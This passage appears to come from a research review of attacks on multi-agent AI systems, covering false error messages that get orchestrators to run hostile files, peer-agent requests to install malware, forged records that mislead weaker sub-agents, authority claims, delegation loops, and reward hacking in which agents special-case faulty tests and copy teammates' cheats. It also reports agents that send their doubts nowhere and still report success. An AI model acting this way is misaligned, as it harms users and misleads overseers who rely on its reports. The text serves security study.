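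Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to improve the server's messages, but the basic attack does not depend on it. A version they wrote by hand still made Mistral Large use almost 38,000 tokens per query on the same tasks, although it succeeded on 62% of queries instead of 78%.

A test that grades only the final answer would pass most of these runs, and monitoring did little better. The researchers asked the model to watch for suspicious behaviour of its own and had two safety models judge the full sequence of calls. Each method flagged less than 3% of the attacks. The safety models look for dangerous content, which a long series of ordinary calls doesn't contain.

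This attack is hard to assign to one layer. The server withheld a result it could have returned at once, which is a fault in the action layer. But the model followed the server's procedure, and whether it should have stopped depends on whether anyone had set a budget. All the runs were simulated, with prepared tool results and tasks that needed only one tool. A commercial agent with several tools might abandon the slow one, or its operator might notice the bill.

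Zhou and colleagues found that limiting tokens or calls per task reduced the damage but often did not stop the attack, because the agent used up most of its allowance. An operator also can't set the limit close to normal use without cutting off legitimate long tasks. If the limit is 20 times the cost of a typical query, an attacker can still multiply the bill for that query by 20.

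## Attack experiments on messages between agents

An agent that receives a message from another agent usually sees the text and a sender's name, but seldom where the content came from. If the travel assistant's sub-agent reports that an airline has dropped its Oslo route, the orchestrator can't tell whether the sub-agent found this on the airline's site or in an attacker's forum post.

Some systems have no orchestrator, and each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another agent of its choice. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each message contains the user's original task, the work completed so far and the work that remains. The message includes no proof of who wrote each part, so the receiver can't check whether an earlier agent changed the user's task.

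Experiments on messages between agents assume one of two attackers. The weaker one controls only content that an honest agent reads, such as a web page. The stronger one controls an agent, perhaps because a third party runs it, and can make it send any message. Success rates for the two attackers are not comparable.

### False errors that redirect a task

Lee and Tiwari had shown in 2024 that hostile text could copy itself from agent to agent. Attacks on orchestration itself, meaning the decisions about which agent acts next and what it does, began with Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They distinguish an agent's data, such as the text of a page, from its metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. An orchestrator relies on metadata to decide what to do when a step fails, so a false error can change its plan. Their attacker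 controls only a file or web page, and the simplest attack has four steps:

1. The user asks the system to open a file that the attacker wrote.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
3. That agent returns the file's text, which imitates an access error and claims that the file has to run as a program before anyone can read it.
4. The orchestrator treats this as a real obstacle and tells a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker control of the machine.

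Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) in five set-ups, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download and run a hostile file. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three styles of false error, and ran each combination ten times. They altered the code-running agent to record attempts instead of carrying them out.

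The paper gives a headline success rate of 45% to 64% for the web attack, depending on the set-up, but its results for individual models average 49% to 77%. It also seems to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages and local files. With GPT-4o mini in one AutoGen set-up, every attempt succeeded.

GPT-4o's results show most clearly that a prompt-level test can badly underestimate the risk from a web attack. When a user openly asked for the malicious action, the model refused 72% of the time and the action never took place. When the request arrived through the web attack, systems using the same model tried to run the hostile code in 58% to 90% of runs.

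In experiments by Triedman and colleagues, an instruction disguised as a status report worked far better than three older indirect prompt injection templates, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. They argue from this gap that their attack differs in kind from indirect prompt injection. That claim is too strong, because hostile text in a page that an agent reads is indirect injection under the usual definition, and three fixed templates are a weak baseline.

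The attack also works without an orchestrator that chooses which agent acts next. In one AutoGen set-up, the agents take turns in a fixed order, and the web attack succeeded there at least as often as in the other set-ups. The false error must therefore have changed what the agents did on their turns.

In some runs, one agent recognised the danger but the group went ahead. Several times in CrewAI, the coding agent wrote warnings into the hostile code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program. The file-reading agent wrote one instead, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. These are individual cases, and their frequency wasn't measured. The CrewAI cases resemble the forum example, in which the sub-agent's doubts never reached the orchestrator.

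The layer that failed is harder to identify in the basic attack. The file-reading agent can return the text accurately and still mislead the orchestrator, because the text arrives where a real error would. If the orchestrator's instructions made it responsible for distinguishing file text from real errors, its reasoning failed. With a separate status field that only the harness could fill in, the false error would have remained ordinary file content. The frameworks offered no such separation, so the message format was probably at least part of the problem.

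### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model will do something for another agent that it would refuse to do for a person. They gave 18 models current in July 2025 six prompts that each ordered the installation of malware. A prompt could reach the model in three ways: a user typed it, the agent found it as invisible text in a document, or a first agent found it in a document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to carry it out. In the third case, the attacker still controls only the document, and neither agent is itself malicious.

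| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Successful pairs of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

An earlier version of the paper put the peer figure at 82%, and that number still circulates.

The percentages in the middle column are high partly because a model counted as vulnerable after one success in up to 18 runs. In the last column, which counts each prompt separately, the success rate through a peer is only seven percentage points higher than with direct injection. Most of the increase comes from the models that resisted best when a user typed the prompt. Llama 4 ran the malware for none of the six typed prompts and for four that came through a peer. Claude Opus 4 went from two to five, Claude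 Sonnet 4 from one to four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from three to five. Five other models ran it for fewer prompts when the prompts came through a peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people. They argue that the agents' internal structure stayed the same across the tests, which leaves trust as the only explanation. But two other things changed along with the sender:

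- **Role:** The second agent's system prompt told it that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. In the direct test, the system prompt described a technical assistant that receives requests from users.
- **Wording:** The typed prompts surrounded the command with urgent and manipulative text. The first agent removed all this and passed on the bare command.

Either change could explain why the cautious models complied. A model that treats pressure as a warning sign would have found none in the peer's message, and a model whose stated job is to carry out other agents' operations has less reason to question them. To isolate the sender's effect, a tester would keep the system prompt and text the same and change only the label identifying the source as a user or an agent. The experiment still shows that a command can pass through an honest agent and arrive in a form that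 is easier to accept.

A smaller test shows that requests from peers don't always succeed. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check whether a network address responds, and tried GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three still ran the attacker's command when it came from a user or a document, but not when it came from a peer, because the second agent kept only the address it needed. When the tool could launch other programs as one of its normal options, the attack through a peer worked on all three again.

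### Injection across a team of six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared attack routes within one system. The system analysed financial documents using an orchestrator and five specialist agents, which handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controlled content that at least one agent processed, but did not control any agent. For each of 14 attacks, they wrote 50 hostile texts and revised those that failed early on. They counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role.

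| Route | Attacks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| Cascades through the orchestrator | 3 | 28% |

Attacks on messages included hiding instructions in one agent's answer to another (36%), imitating the format of system messages (34%), and sending so much text that the receiver's own instructions fell out of its context (28%). A cascade turns one agent's error into a failure of the whole system. It can make the orchestrator send work to the wrong specialist (32%), corrupt the combined result (28%) or keep a compromised job running (24%).

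Tool results were the most effective route, so these figures don't support the idea that agents trust each other above all other sources. The difference between 31% and 28% is small enough to be chance. All the rates are also on the high side, because Paul and Nandy ran each attack on three models from 2024 and reported the highest of the three results. The paper is also unclear about how the attacks on messages began. The attacker supposedly controls only content, but the paper describes some of these attacks as starting from an agent that is already compromised. If the tests started there too, 31% is the success rate of the second step only, and an attacker who first had to compromise an agent would succeed less often.

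Paul and Nandy did not repeat their attacks on a single agent, so their figures can't show whether adding agents makes a system less safe overall. Lupinacci and colleagues made that comparison, and the poisoned document succeeded more often against two agents than against one. But the agent that ran the command had a different system prompt and received different wording in the two-agent test, so the number of agents may not explain the increase.

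### Whom the orchestrator believes

A false identity can also influence an orchestrator before it reads any answers. Harnesses often show the orchestrator which model each sub-agent runs on, and the orchestrator uses this to decide which sub-agents to ask. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator had to act through four sub-agents. One of the four had a risky goal, and the others served the user. The attacker controlled either that sub-agent's context or the model label shown to the orchestrator.

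One label indicated whether a sub-agent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Orchestrators obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were truthful and 74.6% when they were reversed. The paper describes changing the label without changing the model behind it, but its worked examples pair truthful and reversed labels with different sets of sub-agents, so some of the increase may come from the sub-agents themselves. Reversing the labels had a much smaller effect on actions. The risky answer determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

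Disagreement among sub-agents often failed to protect the user. When another sub-agent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on that answer 72% of the time, averaged over 16 combinations of model and harness. That figure applies to few runs, because such contradictions were uncommon. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs, out of 27,826, in which the risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. When there was a contradiction, timing mattered a great deal. In tests where the orchestrator consulted all four sub-agents, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

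The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks under the OpenCode harness but in only 20% under OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every sub-agent the orchestrator requested. This looks like a communication failure that can happen without a forged message. But the harness can't fully explain it, because within OpenClaw the figure ranged from 7% with MiniMax-M2.5 to 61% with GLM-5.2.

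An agent can also lie about its authority while using its real name. In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who controls one or more sub-agents and wants to involve them in work outside their assigned role. Suppose the travel company adds a currency agent from another supplier, and this agent tells the orchestrator that it now coordinates all bookings. If the orchestrator accepts the claim, the supplier receives travel dates and hotel details that a currency agent does not need.

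The researchers built 188 everyday tasks and a supervisor with nine sub-agents. In the main tests, the malicious agent could attack only once, during a task that properly belonged to it. The researchers then gave the supervisor tasks that did not belong to that agent and measured the share in which the supervisor involved it anyway. The table gives this share for four of the six strategies, with the same model running every agent.

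| Model | Bare claim of a wider role | Forged record of past work | Recommendation from misled colleagues | Colleagues refuse to work except through the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 68% | 74% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 69% | 70% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | 99% | 97% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 16% | 63% | 43% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 53% | 35% | 1% |

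Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted forged records almost every time, but it would look fairly safe in a test that used only bare claims. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted nearly everything. Because the same model ran every agent, including the attacker, a stronger model was also a stronger attacker. This explains only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's result, since the three strategies that rely only on the malicious agent's own messages still succeeded against it 73% of the time when Qwen3.8 Flash was the attacker.

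Success here means only taking part in a task, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure what an attacker could do with that access. Users might not notice an attack. Under the same three strategies, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed about as many tasks as it did without an attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell by 17 percentage points. The effect can also outlast the attack, because the supervisor keeps the false claim in memory. In one sequence of 100 tasks with Qwen3.8 Flash, the last of nine attacks came at task 63, but unauthorised participation peaked near task 80, at about 67% of recent tasks.

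Checking the sender's identity would not stop this attack, because the message does come from the currency agent. The supervisor knew the sub-agents' roles and was supposed to treat their messages as results, not as changes to the rules. Under the rule for assigning failures, this is a failure of the supervisor's reasoning, even though the attack was delivered entirely through messages between agents.

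### Chains of delegation without an orchestrator

Laws and colleagues placed one malicious agent in a team of four that used AgentNet, an existing system in which agents pass a task along a chain and no single agent sees the whole task. Each agent had only some of the relevant facts, so none could solve a task alone. The malicious agent could send any message, ignore a task or delay it, but it could not forge a message from another agent.

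Laws and colleagues report the attack's success rate only for runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. Multiplying that rate by the share of runs in which this happened gives the chance that a task fails. These results are for gpt-6.1-sol, the stronger of two models, on tasks that the team of agents solved correctly without an attacker.

| What the malicious agent does | Task reaches it | Wrong answer if reached | Wrong answer overall |
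|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer itself | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Rewrites the user's task | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| Tells an honest agent to give a wrong answer | 73% | 86% | 63% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | 71% | 46% | 33% |
| Alters the record of completed work | 74% | 43% | 32% |

The first attack is the least interesting because anyone who controls the last agent in a chain controls the answer. Telling an honest agent to give the wrong answer is nearly as effective and harder to trace, because the error comes from an agent that nobody has compromised. The two attacks that corrupt only part of the record fail more than half the time, probably because later agents can still work out the answer from other facts.

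Other attacks left most answers correct but wasted resources, much as the slow tool server did. When the malicious agent repeatedly told other agents to send the work back to it, the number of steps rose to about twelve times the original, and accuracy fell from 91% to 82%. Padding the task with extra text made the agents read 7.7 times as many tokens.

The malicious agent could also ask other agents for private information. The researchers measured how closely the text it obtained matched those agents' stored records of relevant past tasks. The overlap was 94% for gpt-6.1-sol and 55% for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which declined such requests more often. For system prompts, the overlap was 1% for gpt-6.1-sol and 33% for Qwen. Laws et al. suggest that OpenAI trained its model to protect system prompts. If so, that training did not carry over to other private text requested by another agent.

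Rewriting the user's task comes closest to a failure of communication alone, although the change came from a malicious agent rather than a fault in the channel. The honest agents further down the chain solved the task they received, and their tools worked, but they could not check from the message whether the task matched what the user had written. A user's signature on the original task would expose the change, but not a false intermediate result, because the malicious agent can validly sign a false result of its own.

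## Experiments comparing one agent with several

A researcher can test whether dividing work among agents creates a new weakness by giving the same task and the same attack to a single agent and then to a group. If the harm appears only in the group, something about the division must have caused it. This design is therefore the strongest test of whether communication between agents is an attack surface of its own. The earlier experiments on messages between agents mostly lacked such a clean comparison.

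Dividing the work still changes several things at once. Each agent sees less of the task, agents must describe their findings to each other, and some may run on a cheaper model. Researchers need further controls to separate these effects.

Adding agents does not always make a system less safe. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave the same harmful requests to 13 arrangements of agents, with the user as the attacker. When GPT-4o worked in a web browser, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. An orchestrator with one helper completed 5%, but an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%, probably because each specialist received only narrow instructions that hid the purpose of the task. The newer GPT-5.4 completed at most 3%, no matter how the researchers divided the roles.

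Earlier results with GPT-4o were just as mixed. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) found that a single agent completed 46% of one set of harmful web tasks, while groups completed 16% to 34%. On a set of harmful coding tasks, the single agent completed 62.5% and the groups 24.5% to 83.7%. By contrast, *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that models that operate computers were consistently easier to attack inside multi-agent frameworks than alone.

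### Forged records and weaker readers

A strong model often plans the work and a cheaper one reads the files. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this arrangement in two unmodified products. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 the sub-agent. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. They also built a reference harness, a short program whose internals they could control.

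The tests used 180 invented facts, such as who designed a treaty, so that no model could know the answers from training. For each fact, the agent searched a store of files and chose between two names. The store contained the genuine record and at least one forgery that supported the wrong name. In most tests, the forgeries had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. They were dated earlier than the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. An error counted only if the agent had answered correctly without the forgery and then gave the forged answer. The attacker only needs to be able to put a file where an agent will read it.

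The table gives the number of errors, out of 180 except where stated.

| Harness and forgery | Orchestrator reads alone | Weaker model reads alone | Orchestrator delegates to weaker model | Orchestrator delegates to equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
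| Reference harness, repeated false reports | 0 of 540 | – | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

The last column is the best evidence that a weak reader matters more than delegation itself. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, errors nearly disappeared, even though the work still passed through a second agent and came back as a report. In a second control, where the store contained no forgery, delegating to the weaker model produced no errors in either product, so summarising alone did not garble the answers.

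For the two products, a difference in instructions could also explain the results. An orchestrator writes its own instructions to the sub-agent, and it tended to ask for a summary of the files, whereas the agent reading alone had to choose between two names. Wang and Mannby could make the instructions identical only in their reference harness. But this difference can't easily explain why equal sub-agents did so well, because they also worked from an orchestrator's instructions.

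The paper's title overstates its results, which support only the more modest claim that a weak reader can make a system far less safe than its orchestrator. With the false expert note, the system made about as many errors as the weaker model did alone, or somewhat fewer. With the combined forgeries, it made 75 errors and Haiku alone made 136, so the pair was much safer than its weakest member. The system also did not simply repeat the weaker model's mistakes, since only 5 of the 20 errors in the first row concerned facts that Haiku had also got wrong alone. Some of this mismatch is chance, because repeated measurements of the same fact disagreed 13% of the time.

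A sub-agent can also be weak in this sense even if it is a newer or generally more capable model. In the reference harness, the sub-agent that led to the most errors was gpt-oss-20b, which is much newer than the GPT-3.5-turbo model it was compared with. In a separate simulation with no files to search, Opus 5 adopted the claim in a forged document 91% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 26%. General ability is a poor guide to which model will resist a forgery, so a developer would have to test the particular model on the kind of reading it will do.

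### What the summaries left out

Claude Code records the sub-agent's messages, so Wang and Mannby could check what the orchestrator received. They looked for any mention that the forged file lacked a proper record of where it came from. Opus 5 pointed this out in all 180 runs when it read the combined forgeries itself, but Haiku's summaries mentioned it in only 96.

Opus 5 made 54 errors in the 84 runs where the summary left out the problem (64%), and 21 in the 96 where the summary mentioned it (22%). This suggests that the missing detail contributed to the errors, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even 22% is far above the single error Opus 5 made when it read the files itself. For the false expert note, the summaries mentioned the problem even less often, in 55 of 180 runs, yet errors were not clearly more common when they omitted it (13% against 7%). The omissions were not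 randomized, so facts that were harder to check could have caused both the omissions and the errors.

Wang and Mannby suggest that an agent loses the occasion to check claims when it delegates. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it read the combined forgeries itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The attack did not transfer to a code repository, where one quick search can verify a claim, but it did work in three other kinds of document store (an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive), with 32 errors in 60 delegated runs and none in 59 direct ones. A proper test of the explanation would keep the delegation and either require or forbid one check of the original record, which Wang and Mannby have not done.

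A simulation showed that missing evidence can mislead strong models. A worker model passed its conclusion to one of five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which had to give the final answer without seeing the source. When an attacker had fooled the worker, the final model repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. It had little chance of avoiding the error because it had only the worker's report. When the five models could see the source record, they made no errors in 780 runs, although the workers were still wrong.

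Reports can lose evidence without any attack. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, introduced a defect at one step, and asked an auditor model to identify where it began. When the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, the auditor was right 26.0% of the time using their reports and 63.9% of the time using the original documents. When the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, it was right about 63% of the time using either source. The loss therefore depended on which model wrote the reports, as it did in Claude Code.

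Each report contained the agent's observations and its guess about where the defect began. In the GPT-4.1 mini chain, when no agent had guessed correctly, the auditor was right only 4.1% of the time. Deleting only the guesses from the reports raised this to 45.2%. When at least one agent had guessed correctly, the same deletion lowered the auditor's accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. A stated conclusion can therefore outweigh the evidence beside it, which may be why Opus 5 sometimes accepted a forgery even when the summary mentioned the forgery's flaws.

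### When delegation made little difference

Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrators to delegate by removing the orchestrator's file tools in Claude Code and telling it to use a sub-agent in Codex. Both products recommend delegating searches of many files, but in ordinary use an orchestrator can usually open a suspicious file itself. The error rates therefore apply to tasks in which the orchestrator relies on the sub-agent's report, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

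Some forgeries fooled the orchestrator even without a sub-agent. A notice claiming to correct the record misled Opus 5 in 31 of 180 runs alone and 128 with delegation. The same notice misled GPT-5.6 Sol in 172 runs alone, so delegation could add few errors. When the researchers removed the two flaws from the notice, both orchestrators nearly always accepted it, with or without a sub-agent. The paper's figure of two errors in 1,080 direct runs excludes these cases. The weak-reader effect appears only when the strong model would have caught the forgery and the weaker one does not. Codex made no errors in either arrangement when the attacker only repeated the false claim, so results from one product may not hold for another.

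Explicit malicious instructions to the agent failed in every setting Wang and Mannby tried, whereas every model that Lupinacci and colleagues tested in 2025 ran malware at least once when another agent asked it to. The two studies' models and tasks differ too much to show whether newer models have improved.

Models also adopted the same false text more often when it arrived as a sub-agent's tool result (102 of 120 runs) than when it arrived as a message from a peer (18 of 39). Delegation itself therefore has some effect, because it delivers another model's claims in the format in which an agent normally receives facts.

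### Groups that use one model throughout

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared a single agent with a group of agents that all ran on the same model as the single agent, so differences in model strength can't explain the results. They also kept the user's task, the tools and the browser the same. The group had a dispatcher, an agent in charge of passwords, and five specialists, such as one for shopping and one for files. The attacker controlled only web content.

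Two of the attacks could work against either a single agent or several. One tried to steal a saved password, and the other the session data that keeps a user logged in. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with each figure based on 36 runs.

| Model | Password, one agent | Password, group | Session data, one agent | Session data, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
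| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

These figures combine runs with ordinary instructions, runs with added security instructions, and runs with an extra planning step. With ordinary instructions only, the difference for GPT-5.4 was larger. The single agent gave away the password in none of 12 runs, while the group did so in 11 of 12. No agent in the group was weaker than the single agent, so the division of work must have contributed. The agent that managed passwords acted on a colleague's request, which may no longer have included the signs that something was wrong. Malla and Siby describe this as a loss of context at each handover.

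GPT-5.2 showed the opposite effect, but its groups were not more careful. In 22 of the 26 failed attempts to steal session data from groups of GPT models, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would also have stopped legitimate work.

The single agent and the group differed in more than architecture, which Malla and Siby treat as the only difference. A specialist needs different instructions from an agent that does everything, and only some agents in the group could use certain tools. The results therefore apply to this way of dividing the work. A group with other roles, or with a central orchestrator that sees every step, might do better or worse.

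### Delegation that never ends

The third attack leads two agents to hand the same piece of work back and forth. The framework running the group can't resolve the loop, so it reports an error and the task stops without giving the user a result. The attacker gains no data from this.

| Model running the group | Ordinary instructions | Added security instructions | Extra planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
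| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary instructions, the attack succeeded in an average of 80% of runs against groups of agents using the first three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned of a suspicious request in 92% of its runs and never reached the page that completes the loop. Each cell has only 12 runs, so smaller differences, such as 58% against 50%, are weak evidence.

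Malla and Siby did not run this attack on single agents, because a single agent has no other agent to delegate to. The attack's failure against single agents follows from the design and was not measured. A single agent can still waste time in a loop of its own, as it did with the slow tool server, but it can't wait for another agent that is waiting for it.

The crash depends on how CrewAI, the framework used in the experiment, handles delegation. It treats each handover as a tool call that must receive an answer, so a second handover in the opposite direction leaves the first one unanswered. A framework that tracked which agent was waiting for which could refuse the second handover. The agents may also have contributed to the crash by breaking their instructions. The sample instructions for one specialist forbid it to pass work back to the agent that delegated it. If the other specialists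 had the same rule, the attack got them to break it and the harness did not enforce it.

Few users would learn that an attack had caused the error they saw. The GPT models never warned of an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 warned of one in 11% of its runs, and nearly all of those runs included added security instructions. Because a successful attack looks like an ordinary software error, an operator who counts only stolen data or harmful actions would probably record it as a bug.

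### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad conduct can also spread among agents without an outside attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check by cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

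The study includes 17 experiments with six commercial models. In its total of 20,111 agents, each agent is counted once for every round it worked. About 80% of that total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions rather than to teamwork. The sentence said that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

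The record had a much larger effect once it contained a cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the agents that then read the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%.

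The label therefore seems to work partly as permission, but it can't be the only influence. The next agent also sees the cheat's code, which passes a test that honest code can't. Vaid considers both explanations, and the high rate of copying after a rejection suggests that the example matters even without approval.

To test how far cheating would spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Submissions were not labelled. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. In a further experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem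 in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the system had accepted it.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat. But other Claude models have copied cheats. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models to interfere with the software that grades their code, then showed the results to agents without that training. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the kind of cheat that spread most in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on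 how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. The two studies tested different models and kinds of cheating. A model may also fail to copy a cheat because it doesn't understand it.

Hu and colleagues also analyse when cheating grows as agents learn from one another's work. Let x be the share of cheats among the accepted examples. Each agent sees k examples, cheats with probability θ if exactly one of them is a cheat, and succeeds honestly with probability u if none is. While cheats are rare, an agent sees one with probability of about kx, so the share in the next generation is roughly:

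x′ ≈ (kθ / u) x

Cheating grows if kθ is greater than u, where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it copies a single cheat among them, and u is the success rate of honest attempts. Suppose agents see five examples and copy a single cheat 10% of the time. If honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the share of cheats falls by almost half in each generation. If they succeed 30% of the time, it grows by two thirds. This fits the results of Hu and colleagues, who found that honest solutions diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but that cheating on hard tasks often persisted after the original cheater had left.

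### Three causes compared

Lost evidence, circular delegation and imitation arise under different conditions. Evidence is most likely to get lost when a reader misses or omits a detail and nobody returns to the source. A delegation loop requires at least two agents that can assign work to each other, and it can occur even if both are strong. Imitation requires an agent to see a cheat that works, and is more likely if the agent also sees a sign of approval. Replacing a weak sub-agent with a strong one would therefore have prevented most of the errors in Claude Code, but it might not prevent delegation loops or imitation.

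Only circular delegation requires a group. A single agent can lose evidence when its harness summarises a long conversation, and it can also imitate a bad example. In Vaid's test, 72 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 did when the record presented it as a teammate's. Working in a group makes such failures more likely because agents constantly read one another's work, but most of the effect came from the example and its label.

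None of the three is purely a communication failure. In Claude Code, the weaker model often accepted the forgery when it read the files on its own, which is a reasoning failure. The lost provenance is a communication failure only if the sub-agent followed its instructions and the report format had no place for doubts. In Vaid's teams, the record was accurate, but the agents broke an explicit rule. The delegation loop probably combines faulty reasoning with a harness that failed to enforce a limit.

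*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case. The researchers protected each of three agents with CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans the work never reads text from outsiders. The first agent, an orchestrator, used a second to fetch information about job applicants from a database, where an attacker had hidden an instruction. It then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague. The first two agents followed their original plans, but the orchestrator's message placed the database text inside the third agent's instructions. CaMeL required the third agent to trust its instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

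The message had one field for both the request and the data, so the third agent could not tell them apart. A single agent under the same design would have kept the database text away from its planning model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that the weakness is general. If agents in a hierarchy can freely pass tool results to each other and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text shape another agent's plan. In a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, however, such attacks succeeded in only about nine of 4,745 runs against individually protected agents. The original benchmark's attacks were aimed at single agents, so attacks on the boundary between agents might succeed more often.

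## Incidents and demonstrations on deployed agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the conditions and used simulated tools or copies of code. Evidence from products in use comes in three forms: researchers demonstrate attacks on shipped products, usually with their own accounts; investigators confirm attacks that harmed somebody; and security companies count the attempts they detect.

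### What these reports show about frequency

A demonstration, like a confirmed flaw in a tool's code, shows that a product can fail but not how often attackers have exploited it. Researchers also rarely publish failed attempts, so a long list of demonstrations doesn't show that most products are vulnerable.

Confirmed attacks prove that a harm has happened, but they probably overrepresent losses that are easy to notice. A stolen cryptocurrency payment leaves a public record, whereas the owner of an agent that quietly copies an email to a stranger may never find out.

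Estimating the number of victims from a count of attempted attacks also requires the share of attempts that reach an agent and the share of those that succeed. If a company finds 10,000 hostile web pages, and agents open 1% of them and follow the instructions on 1% of those they open, there is one victim. If both shares are 10%, there are 100. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they count, so it is worth checking what they included.

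### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude work in the accounts a user has open. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security reported a flaw in it, which The Hacker News (2026) confirmed by unpacking the current version. A click on Anthropic's website could start any of nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The extension didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked, so another extension with access to the site could start these tasks.

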